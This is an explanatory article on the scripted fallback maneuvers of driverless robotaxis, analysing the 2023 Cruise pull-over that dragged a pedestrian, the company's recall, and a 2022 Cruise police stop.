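# Scripted fallback maneuvers of driverless vehicles that misfire in unforeseen situations

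## What a fallback maneuver is and how a driverless car picks one

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer drives with no human at the controls. The computer, sensors and software that do the driving make up its *automated driving system*. Several companies run such cars as taxis, usually called robotaxis, in cities in the United States and China. Sooner or later a car gets into a situation where it cannot or should not keep driving normally, such as when a part fails, another vehicle hits it, it loses its data link to the company, or its software cannot interpret the street ahead. Engineers prepare a response for these situations, called a *fallback maneuver*. The car stops where it is, pulls over and parks, or stops and waits for advice from a person working remotely. The condition that starts the maneuver is its *trigger*.

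Fallback maneuvers are meant to make a dangerous situation safer, but they have sometimes made it worse. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in San Francisco. Groups of Cruise cars also stalled in 2022 and 2023 when their data links failed. To explain such events, investigators must find out what the car's software had recorded about its surroundings, which component produced that record, and which preset response followed.

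### The parts of an automated driving system

Engineers usually describe the system as a chain of steps. First, sensors record the surroundings many times a second, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Perception turns these recordings into a list of objects, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a position, a speed, and a track that identifies it as the same object from one moment to the next. Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds, and planning then picks a path and a speed for the car. Most robotaxis also carry a detailed stored map with labels for lanes, road edges and crossings, and an error in the map can lead to as bad a plan as an error in perception.

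Fault monitoring runs alongside this chain. Software in Cruise's cars continuously checked the critical hardware and programs, according to *Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2023), an investigation Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent after the October 2023 crash. If the software found a malfunction, it could switch the car to a backup system or start a maneuver to stop the car.

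Some of these parts are *learned components*, whose behavior engineers fit to data by machine learning. For example, a neural network learns to recognize a pedestrian from behind in the rain by training on a very large number of labeled examples. Other parts follow *hand-written rules*, in which an engineer specifies a condition and a response in advance, such as braking if the main computer stops reporting. Most current systems use learned components for perception and prediction. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction component as an end-to-end deep learning model that took in tracked objects and scene information and produced likely trajectories.

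Planning varies more from company to company. Many planners combine learned proposals with hand-written limits, and some developers now train a single network to handle most of the steps from sensor data to a driving path. Redactions cover most of Exponent's description of planning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Cruise's planner was learned from data.

Engineers usually still hand-write the code that monitors faults and chooses a fallback maneuver. They do this because serious faults and crashes are rare, which leaves little data to learn from, and because they want to be able to check, before the car goes on the road, what it will do if its main computer fails.

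Cruise's response to a collision shows how the two kinds of part work together. Exponent describes a detector that compared several streams of data with a threshold. When they exceeded it, the software registered a possible collision and estimated its severity, ranked by the likelihood of injury. The estimate depended partly on the type of object and the place of impact. The software classed objects as either large, such as motor vehicles, or small. The small category included anything the system had failed to classify, and everything in it counted as a *vulnerable road user*, a person on the road who is not inside a vehicle. The place of impact could be the front, rear, left side or right side. The severity ranking then determined how the car should stop.

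That has the form of a hand-written rule, though much of its input came from object tracking. It treats unclassified objects as cautiously as pedestrians. But a rule of this form acts on the category it receives, however uncertain the estimate behind it. The response to "left side" is the same whether the tracker had two seconds of clear data or only briefly detected one limb.

### What "minimal risk condition" means

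The terms used here come from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, wrote the 2021 edition with the international standards body ISO, and that edition was in force for most of the period relevant here. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels. Robotaxis are at Level 4, where the system drives without human supervision under the conditions its builder designed it for. These conditions are called the *operational design domain* and can include particular streets, weather and hours of the day.

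In J3016, fallback for a Level 4 car is the system's own response when a failure keeps it from driving reliably or when the car leaves its design domain. The goal is a *minimal risk condition*, defined as "a stable, stopped condition" that a user or the system may bring about after the fallback "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". At Level 3, a human on standby may perform the fallback, but a Level 4 system has to be capable of performing it alone. SAE International also notes that driving and fallback are separate functions, and a system that can perform the first may be unable to perform the second.

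The term "fallback maneuver" also covers responses that companies prepare for events outside that definition. For example, Cruise's cars had a scripted response to a collision with a pedestrian, which can happen without breaking anything in the car or taking it out of its design domain.

The definition is weaker than the name suggests. J3016 refers only to *reducing* the risk of a crash, which does not cover a person already pinned under the car or an ambulance held up behind it. Philip Koopman, who works on safety engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in a footnote to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the term guarantees a stable stop, but not necessarily the lowest available risk. He adds that J3016 disclaims any safety scope. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which has since replaced that edition, states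 that it is "not a safety standard" and offers no guidance on safe operation.

The term also doesn't specify where the car ends up. Under the 2021 text, a minimal risk condition may be a stop in the current path of travel, a spot outside the active lanes, or the company's depot. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. According to *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, where the car stops depends on the road and the fault. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop where it is.

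International rules are heading the same way. The United Nations (2026) sent a draft regulation on approving automated driving systems to its treaty parties on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues the drafting papers, proposed guidance on the draft explains that the requirements specify when a car must reach such a condition but leave open both the process and the end state. GlobalAutoRegs also records that another drafting paper replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the draft's tables with the more modest "fallback to a *mitigated* risk condition". The change of name does not settle what counts as success. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, notes in its rationale that the text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe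 place. A company could therefore log a stop on a railway crossing as a successful fallback.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a paper on controlling or guiding vehicles from a distance, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that a vehicle that acts without first examining its surroundings has not performed a "minimal risk maneuver". It may happen to end in a stable stop, they write, but so might any other action it could have taken. To minimize risk, a system has to compare its options, which a car does not do if it always brakes in a straight line when it loses its remote connection. The comparison requires some knowledge of who is nearby and how each option might affect them.

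This argument about a word has practical consequences. If the name requires an assessment, then "the car reached a minimal risk condition" means only that the car stopped, not that it took the right action. A car that has lost its main computer may be unable to assess anything, and by this standard it has no minimal risk maneuver left. Brettin and colleagues accept that consequence. They propose equipping the vehicle with a system used only for the maneuver, and allowing the vehicle only where that system can do its job. This is expensive and, as they note, contradicts an ISO standard under which the maneuver belongs to the automated driving system itself. They also acknowledge that even a properly chosen maneuver may leave more risk than is acceptable. In addition, a car can assess its surroundings incorrectly.

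### What each option costs

J3016 mentions a strategy of weighing the risks of carrying on, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Carrying on makes sense for small faults. For other faults, there are four main options.

*Stopping at once* means braking hard. It keeps the car from traveling further into, or over, something it has hit or cannot see, and it needs very little working equipment, but a driver following behind may not be able to stop in time. Several of the researchers on the Brettin paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the follower reacted, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback can be unsafe. In a separate standard on remote operation, which Brettin and colleagues quote, BSI similarly states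 that braking to a halt without steering will probably not be a low-risk choice in many situations on the road.

A *stop in lane* is a controlled halt in the car's current lane. Gentler braking gives the vehicles behind more time to react, but the stopped car is then an obstacle, and its danger depends almost entirely on where it stands. On a quiet residential street it is a nuisance. Just past a blind curve it can cause a collision, and across the exit of a fire station it can block fire engines. Passengers who get out may also step into traffic. The harm grows faster than the number of cars. Traffic can get around one stopped robotaxi, but a dozen with the same fault on neighboring blocks can close a district. This is a *mass stall*, in which a shared cause immobilizes many vehicles of one fleet at the same time.

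If the automated driving system itself stops working, for instance because backup power failed after main power, a separate vehicle function may still bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. In J3016, SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback. Ordinary usage ignores this distinction, and the two look the same to a bystander.

A *pull-over* takes the car out of traffic before it stops. Cruise's version, the "outermost lane stop", was meant to move the car away from active traffic after a trigger. A pull-over keeps the stopped car from blocking traffic and removes most of the rear-end risk. But the car has to keep driving, so its steering must work, its sensors must be able to detect the space beside it, and its map or perception must be able to find a place to stop. The car may also cross a cycle lane on the way. If it has just hit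 something, it will move before anyone has checked what it hit.

The car can also *wait for remote assistance*. Remote staff respond to a request from the car by answering a question or suggesting a path, while the automated driving system continues to steer and brake. (In remote *driving*, a person steers and brakes over the link.) Unlike the other options, assistance brings human judgment to a scene the software could not interpret. However, it takes seconds at best and depends on a working link and an available staff member. Until the response comes, the car is usually stopped in a lane, with all the drawbacks of stopping there.

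A remote operator can also guide a car into a place where it has no fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe a robotaxi that reaches a construction site outside its design domain. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection degrades halfway through. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated driving system was never designed for the site, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a sensible stop. The car might hit construction workers or another vehicle, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind.

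Of the four options, the maneuvers that leave the car in the best place also require the most from a system that has just run into trouble. Hard braking needs working brakes, but a good pull-over depends on nearly everything that normal driving does.

### Cruise's ladder from fault to response

Cruise's software assigned a malfunctioning car to a numbered *degraded state* based on how much driving capability the car had left to reach a minimal risk condition. Higher numbers meant less capability. Exponent reproduces the scheme from Cruise's November 2022 safety report.

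| State | Condition of the car | Prescribed response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless malfunction, full driving and fallback capability | Carry on for the rest of the shift, then service |
| DS2 | Tolerated malfunction in a safety system | Finish the current mission, under stricter driving limits if needed, and return to the depot; no new assignments |
| DS3 | Malfunction that puts driving or fallback ability at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road, park, switch on hazard lights |
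| DS4 | Partial loss of the primary driving functions; secondary functions take over | Slow gradually while steering to a safe place clear of high-risk areas such as intersections, park, switch on hazard lights |
| DS5 | Total loss of the primary driving functions | Stop quickly in the lane, park, switch on hazard lights |

From DS3 upward, a field team had to come and collect the car.

This is sensible engineering. A car that can't see well should not change lanes, and each successive rung of the ladder requires less driving. The responses are also predictable, so a tester can provoke a DS4 fault on a closed track and check that the car slows and avoids the intersection. None of the responses require a remote worker.

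The ladder sorts cars by their own health, though, and considers the street only at some steps. DS3 and DS4 call for a "safe location", which the car has to find using perception and the map. DS5 prescribes the same maneuver beside an empty parking lot as in the middle of a busy junction. The cars least able to judge their position therefore stop wherever they happen to be, and other road users have to deal with the result. The scheme also depends on a correct diagnosis. A healthy car that wrongly registers a total loss will halt in traffic for no reason, and a car that misses a serious fault will drive on.

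Collisions had a separate ranking that ran in the opposite direction, with a lower level meaning a greater risk of injury. In both rankings, the software assigned the event to a category, and the category determined the maneuver.

### A rule that is right on average

Fixed rules of this sort can be good policy and still do terrible things. A small invented example shows how. **All the numbers in it are illustrative; none comes from a company or a crash record.**

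Suppose engineers must decide in advance whether a robotaxi on a city street should stop in its lane or pull over when something triggers a fallback maneuver. In 999 of every 1,000 such events, nothing unusual is near the car. In the remaining one, a person is lying under the car, undetected by its sensors. An ordinary collision with another vehicle counts as 10 points of harm, and dragging someone counts as 100. Stopping in the lane carries a 2% chance of a collision. Pulling over reduces that chance to 0.2%, but the car will certainly drag anyone underneath it. The example leaves out the injuries that person already has.

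| Rule | Expected harm, nobody under the car | Expected harm, person under the car | Average per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Pull over | 0.002 × 10 = 0.02 | 100 | 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 0.12 |

Over 10,000 triggers, pulling over incurs about 1,200 penalty points, 40% fewer than the 2,000 for stopping in lane. On these figures, an engineer would do well to choose it. But about 1,000 of its 1,200 points come from ten events in which it is 500 times worse than stopping in lane.

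Those ten events are hard to foresee. A company that had logged 500 triggers would have about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never having met one. In that case, its records would contain no sign of the 100, and the pull-over would look ten times better than the stop in lane, 0.02 against 0.2. But stopping in lane becomes the better rule once the rare case happens more than about once in 555 triggers.

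How often a person is under the car also depends on what triggered the maneuver. One in 1,000 might be a reasonable average across all triggers, most of which are electrical faults and lost links, but finding a person under the car is much more common after a collision. If it happens in one in 50 collisions, the average harm of pulling over rises to about 2.0 points, ten times that of staying put. A rule that suits a failed sensor can therefore be a bad rule after a collision.

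The obvious remedy is for the car to check for people underneath it before moving, and to stay where it is if the check detects someone. At the original rate of one in 1,000, a check that catches 90% of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others reduces average harm from 0.12 to about 0.04, even counting the false alarms. This works only if the check can detect what the first sensors missed. If it relies on the same lidar that missed the person and catches none of the real cases, the false alarms still leave cars stopped in traffic needlessly, and average harm rises slightly to 0.13.

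## Cruise, October 2023: the pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian on a street in San Francisco. Its software had no record of her lying underneath, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The public record on this crash is unusually detailed because Cruise paid for two investigations and released both reports. Exponent looked for the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) submitted the law firm's report to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and attached Exponent's analysis as an appendix. Neither investigator was disinterested. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and Cruise redacted much of Exponent's report before publication. Koopman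 merges the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both show the company in the best possible light.

### Before the robotaxi hit her

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand of two lanes, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both set off across the intersection. About two seconds later a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. She stayed on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds and then fell into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

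In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith worries that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become shorthand for the whole incident. He calls that phrase as incomplete as Cruise's first statement, which left out the dragging.

Until the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's perception had worked well. Exponent found that a lidar had detected the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, and that the software had correctly classified and tracked both her and the Nissan from then on. It found no sensor, computer or software failure that could have contributed. A learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane by the time the car arrived, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent walking across its path.

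That forecast was correct, but Koopman still objects to the acceleration. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a car that speeds up based on a confident forecast has less time to react if the person does something unexpected.

By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's, and found no conflict. It did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman, or where she might end up if it did. An anonymous former industry executive told the programmer Dan Luu, who published notes on the reports, that most, perhaps all, self-driving cars at the time lacked this kind of scene understanding.

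After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software lost track of her two seconds before the robotaxi reached her. It then detected her on and off, and last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. The car finally braked for a patch of "occupied space" in front of it. It began to brake and steer right 0.25 seconds before contact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", though nearly all of that braking came after contact.

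### From contact to the final stop

Exponent counted time from the moment the front bumper touched her.

| Seconds after contact | What happened | What the software registered or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Detects a collision and places it on the side of the car |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock braking cuts in |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop | Rejects the spot as a place to stay |
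| 1.83 | The car sets off again with her underneath | Carries out an outermost lane stop |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | Traction control cuts in |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car | The pull-over is already under way |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned out of step with the others | Enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with its left rear tire on her legs | |

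The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. During the seven seconds of dragging, the car reached 7.7 mph.

### How a frontal impact led to a pull-over

The collision detector correctly registered that the car had hit something. The software also correctly assigned what it had hit to the small-object category, which it handled as a vulnerable road user.

The software got the place of impact wrong. To work out where an object had struck the car, it looked up the object's track from just before the collision, and those tracks depended on lidar. But the pedestrian had landed face down in the left part of the lane, so close to the approaching car that the lidars had almost no view of her. Koopman attributes this to the car's own body blocking its sensors. Only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out toward the next lane. The detections were too inconsistent to give a good track,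 and the one the software used wrongly put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

That determined the preset response. A frontal impact with a vulnerable road user would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. A side impact counted as less severe and triggered an outermost lane stop. The distinction makes some sense, since a car that brushes someone with its side is more likely to knock the person away than to run them over. Here it meant that an error of a few feet in the estimated position of one object changed the response from staying still to driving on.

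The car could still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane behind a row of flexible posts to its right. Exponent concluded that this first stopping position met the requirement for an outermost lane stop. But the stored map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position and searched for a better one farther on.

In the post announcing the findings, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but "not a leading cause" of the pull-over. That ranking is debatable because, by Exponent's description, the dragging required both errors. If the car had correctly placed the impact at its front, it would have made an emergency stop regardless of the map. Even after the wrong diagnosis, it would probably have met the requirement to reach the outermost lane without moving if the map had labeled the lane edge correctly.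 This is uncertain because Cruise redacted the criteria for an acceptable stopping place, and the car's first position may have failed some of them for another reason.

Cruise also blacked out the tables that link the type of collision to its severity and the severity to a response. Outsiders therefore know that the combination of a vulnerable road user and a side impact led to a pull-over, but not which other combinations did, how the software scored severity, or why the engineers accepted any movement after a car had struck a person. Smith points out that Cruise even redacted the number of cameras on the car, which is hard to defend as a trade secret that outweighs the public's interest in the crash.

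Before a meeting with federal regulators the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, prepared an answer to why the car had moved. The meeting notes, which Luu transcribed, record it as "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover." Quinn Emanuel attributes the "minor collision" label to Cruise's remote assistance staff. It is very unlikely that their label caused the movement, since the car set off 1.83 seconds after contact and the staff were not connected until some time later. It seems more likely that the software itself had rated the collision as low severity, and that Cruise's engineers had intended the car to pull over after a collision of that severity.

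If so, every component worked as designed. Koopman calls such hazards *functional insufficiencies*, a term from the international standard ISO 21448 for cases where a system works as built but is inadequate for the situation. Exponent's finding that nothing had failed is therefore not reassuring, because a workshop inspection of the car that afternoon would have found nothing to repair.

### The wrong class did not matter, but the wrong position did

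Exponent ruled out a neural network's failure to recognize the pedestrian as the reason the car pulled over and dragged her. After a collision, the software handled an unclassified small object exactly as it handled a pedestrian. If it had labeled her correctly up to the moment of contact but misjudged her position, it would still have pulled over.

Cruise's engineers had written a cautious default for failures of classification, and it worked as intended, but the unredacted text describes no such default for failures to locate the impact. The software could have treated a side impact with a poorly tracked object as a possible frontal one and kept the car stopped. Instead it passed only "side" to the hand-written rule, which acted on it.

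The cautious default did not help her either. Being treated as a pedestrian meant that the car would stay still after hitting her only if it had hit her with its front.

It is less clear how much machine learning contributed to the wrong position, because Cruise redacted most of Exponent's account of its perception software. Better training could not have helped the lidar detect the parts of her body that were out of its view, but it might have helped with the cameras. The left wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the moment of contact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that Cruise had apparently not trained the system on images of legs sticking out from under a car. Few such images exist, and ordinary driving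 would not supply them.

The car also had evidence that did not depend on recognizing anyone. It had tracked a pedestrian for over half a minute and lost track of her a car's length away, right after another vehicle hit her. It had then struck an object, its front wheel had run over something, and its anti-lock brakes had activated. Each of these might have an innocent explanation, but together they pointed fairly clearly to a person under the car. Nothing in the published account suggests that the software combined them or revisited its first estimate of the place of impact.

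### Another preset response ended the dragging

The software stopped the car because a fault monitor tripped, not because it had found her. As the car pulled forward, her body obstructed its wheels. Traction control activated at 3.8 seconds, and over the next two seconds the left rear wheel's rotation diverged enough from that of the other wheels to trip the monitor. According to the timeline that Luu transcribed, the monitor flagged a failed wheel speed sensor. The car then entered a degraded state that required it to stop.

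This response, too, was based on a mistaken diagnosis. As far as anyone has reported, the wheel speed sensor was fine, and its readings were odd because the car was dragging a person. The rule for a suspected sensor fault happened to be to stop, which was the right action. If her body had lain differently and left the wheels turning freely, the monitor would not have detected a fault, and the car would have continued pulling over. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that the cars were programmed to travel up to 100 feet or one full block looking for a safe place to stop, and that it was good this one had stopped after 20 feet.

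Exponent describes the last step as an immediate stop. Koopman disagrees because Cruise's own scheme calls for gradual slowing in that state, and the timeline supports him. The car took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of no more than about 0.12 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), whereas it had braked at an average of 0.44 g after the first impact. The gradual stop prolonged the dragging of the pedestrian under the car, although slowing gradually is sensible for a car with a bad sensor and traffic behind it.

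### Whether the first impact was avoidable

In its post announcing the findings, Cruise said the robotaxi had "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent was more careful and wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, working from the same figures, thinks the car could have avoided the collision.

Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid any contact. At that point it was 21.5 feet away and traveling at 18.4 mph. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane at the same moment, so a car that began to react only once she was in its lane would have needed a reaction time of zero.

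The actual car took 0.53 seconds from her landing to its first braking command. Koopman stresses that stopping in time was physically possible. In *Lessons* he concedes that a reasonable reader might allow a real system some delay, and that designers have to weigh fast reactions against "phantom braking" for obstacles that are not there. But a shorter delay would have reduced the force of the impact. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have done so, although it did not calculate by how much. Better hardware would not have made much difference in the 0.25 seconds of braking that took place. In data Luu examined, a car with upgraded tires and brakes needed about 0.8 seconds to stop from the same speed.

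The argument changes if time is counted from when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Braking at any point in the first 2.1 seconds would have been early enough. At roughly 18 mph, the robotaxi covered about 75 feet between the two impacts, more than three times the distance that Exponent's calculation required. It is hard to see how the robotaxi could have failed to stop in time if its computer had reacted to the first collision, and Exponent's statement to the contrary seems inconsistent with its own numbers. Cruise redacted the table of stopping distances, so outsiders cannot check whether it explains the discrepancy.

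Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have done better. It estimated 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a driver only had to stop before reaching the place where she lay, and with braking that could take longer than 2.9 seconds. Someone who reacted in 2.0 seconds would have started braking about a tenth of a second before it was too late and might just have missed her. Most drivers in Exponent's range would still have hit her, so its conclusion holds for the typical driver. But the comparison is a weak defense of a driverless car, whose selling points include quick reactions and a view in all directions.

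The robotaxi had no rule to brake for a collision in the next lane, and Cruise staff thought it unfair to expect one. After California regulators raised the idea in a meeting, one executive wrote to a colleague that such questions were "insane hypotheticals". Koopman argues that a vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable, and that the software need not predict the body's exact path, only slow down when a nearby collision looks likely. This would have been an ordinary hand-written rule using inputs the car already had.

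### Why the car did not wait for help

Cruise's remote assistance staff worked in Arizona, several hundred miles away. They did not watch the cars continuously, and each car's software determined when to stop and wait for their advice. After this impact the car contacted them, but according to Koopman it began to pull over without waiting for an answer to its request for guidance.

In the text that Cruise released, Exponent's only explanation for this choice is the general aim of clearing the traffic lane. Koopman suggests that complaints about robotaxis blocking lanes may have encouraged the design, but he has no document to support this.

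Waiting would very likely have prevented the dragging. Within seconds of the impact, the car had sent the remote team in Arizona a three-second video clip of the collision, with sound. About ten days later, a Cruise employee interviewed members of that team. According to the interview notes, one recalled the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and bumps that "you could see and hear". Another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either of them, so these recollections are untested. But a person who had seen the clip would very probably not have sent the car forward. When firefighters and police arrived, they asked the remote staff several times to make sure that the car did not move.

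A car stopped in a traffic lane at night is also a hazard, as Cruise could have argued, but in this case the hazard would have been brief. The remote team was connected within five seconds of contact, about three seconds after the first stop. Even if the staff had taken another half minute to look at the pictures, the risk of a rear-end collision in that time on a city street with a 25 mph limit would have been small compared with the risk of driving over someone. However, the software had to choose whether to wait before it was clear whether the collision warranted waiting, and it had registered a minor side impact. A rule that makes the car wait only after severe collisions depends on the software estimating severity correctly.

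### Whether a ban on moving would have been enough

Koopman therefore argues that, while the technology remains immature, a car should not move after a collision that may have injured someone until a human approves the movement. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, he adds that before any movement, the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, must be unambiguous.

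On the published facts, a simple ban would have prevented the dragging. The software correctly determined that a collision had occurred and that the object may have been a person, which are the only two inputs the ban needs. Its two errors, about the place of impact and the lane markings in the map, would not have affected the ban. The condition about unambiguous positions is harder to implement. The software had a false position for the pedestrian, so it would also have needed a measure of how reliable its own track was.

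The ban would not have prevented the rest of her injuries from the robotaxi, because the front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after contact, well before any decision about pulling over. The ban would also not help if the collision detector missed a light contact, such as a child's hand or a slow push against someone already on the ground.

The main objection to a ban is the number of cars it would strand. The *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports that the agency reviewed 2,759 incident reports from Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved some conflict with a pedestrian, and five of those conflicts were collisions. A ban that applied only after a car had hit a pedestrian would have held up traffic five times in those reports.

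In practice the ban would apply more often, because the software grouped pedestrians with other small objects. It would also have to cover contact with traffic cones, loose branches and trash cans. Nobody outside Cruise knows how many such contacts there were. After each one, the car would stop for perhaps a minute while a remote worker looked at the video. If the data link failed or no one was free to answer, the car would be stuck until a crew arrived.

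Staying put after a collision can also be the wrong choice. A car left on a railway crossing or in front of fast traffic may need to move at once, so the ban needs exceptions, and applying them requires interpreting the scene again. Still, Koopman's ban is a better default than Cruise's rule because it keeps the car in place unless someone finds a reason to move it. Cruise's car moved unless the software found a reason to stay, which was hard to detect with a person under the bumper. In its comparison with a human driver, Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without finding out what it was, which supports Koopman's position.

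Koopman also proposed keeping a trained safety driver in the car. The driver could have shut the system down after the first bump, and might have braked earlier. This would very probably have worked, but it would have meant giving up driverless service for the time being.

### The recall

On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

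Cruise's fleet came to a halt mostly because of how the company had handled the facts. On 3 October it showed several agencies a video of the crash over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging, and it let reporters continue to believe that the car had stopped at once. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found bad leadership and poor judgment but no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, although it interviewed only Cruise's side.

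Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere two days later and then recalled the software in 950 vehicles (federal recall 23E-086). In its filing, Cruise attributed the defect to the collision detection subsystem, which might order a pull-over when the car should stay where it was. Cruise wrote that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. In its acknowledgment of the recall, NHTSA (2023) added that the extra movement could cause another crash.

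In the filing, Cruise used old driving data and simulations to estimate that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance would be about 39% at a rate of one in 10 million miles, and about 5% at one in 100 million. A single crash cannot establish the true rate, but it fits the more pessimistic estimate better. The crash is also harder to dismiss as an "edge case" if a company plans to grow, since Cruise's own figures imply between one and ten such crashes a year for a fleet that drives 100 million miles annually.

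Cruise updated the software of the same subsystem and said that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The company did not publish what it had changed, which may have been the estimate of where an impact occurred, the response to a side impact, or something else. The Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that the update was supposed to make the system better at determining whether to stay or move out of traffic, depending on the nature of the crash. The car was therefore still allowed to move after some collisions, and the decision still depended on its own assessment of the crash, which was now more likely to be correct for this kind of collision.

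Cruise installed the update in its test cars, which had human supervisors on board, and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had left the robotaxi business and had no automated driving systems running on public roads.

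## Cars that moved off after stopping: Cruise 2022 and Zoox 2025

In two other San Francisco incidents, an empty robotaxi stopped with a person close by and then drove on. In April 2022 the person was a police officer on foot, and in May 2025 it was a scooter rider who had fallen to the ground. These incidents help to test whether the October 2023 dragging, which took an unusual chain of events, was a one-off.

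### The police stop

At about 10 p.m. on 1 April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a Cruise car because its headlights were off, according to Mahoning Matters' *Driverless car is pulled over by cops, but then it drives away*. A bystander's video of the stop spread widely a week later. *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police* (Crowe, 2022) describes the car waiting at a red light with a patrol car behind it. The light turned green, but the car stayed put while an officer walked up and tried the locked driver's door. As he headed back to his patrol car, the robotaxi drove off across the intersection, then pulled over less than ten seconds later and flashed its hazard lights.

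Fortune (2022) wrote that the car "appeared to make a run for it", but according to Cruise, a person had ordered the move. Cruise first replied on Twitter that the car had "yielded to the police vehicle, then pulled over to the nearest safe location", "as intended", which sounds like an automatic routine. The next day, the company emailed Crowe a fuller account. The car had stopped in its lane. Once it was clear that the police wanted this particular car, and the officer had moved away from it, "Cruise personnel directed" it to pull over at the nearest safe place, which was across the intersection.

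The Cruise car appeared to flee the officer because of its standard for a safe stopping place. It was stopped at a green light, blocking a lane at the entrance to an intersection, and Cruise's fallback scheme counted intersections among the high-risk areas to avoid. The nearest spot that met the standard was across the intersection, so the car had to drive away from the officer to reach it. Nobody watching could have distinguished this from an escape attempt until the car stopped again a few seconds later.

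Human drivers often make the same move, but they first point to a spot up ahead and the officer nods. In April 2022 the person who chose the spot was far from the officer, and nothing in Cruise's account suggests that anyone told the officer what the car was about to do. Cruise did have a dedicated phone line for the police. The Detroit News reported that a screen inside the car showed a phone number and that passengers could press a button to talk to staff, but neither is much use to an officer outside a locked car. The paper also noted that the industry had no real standard procedures for such stops yet.

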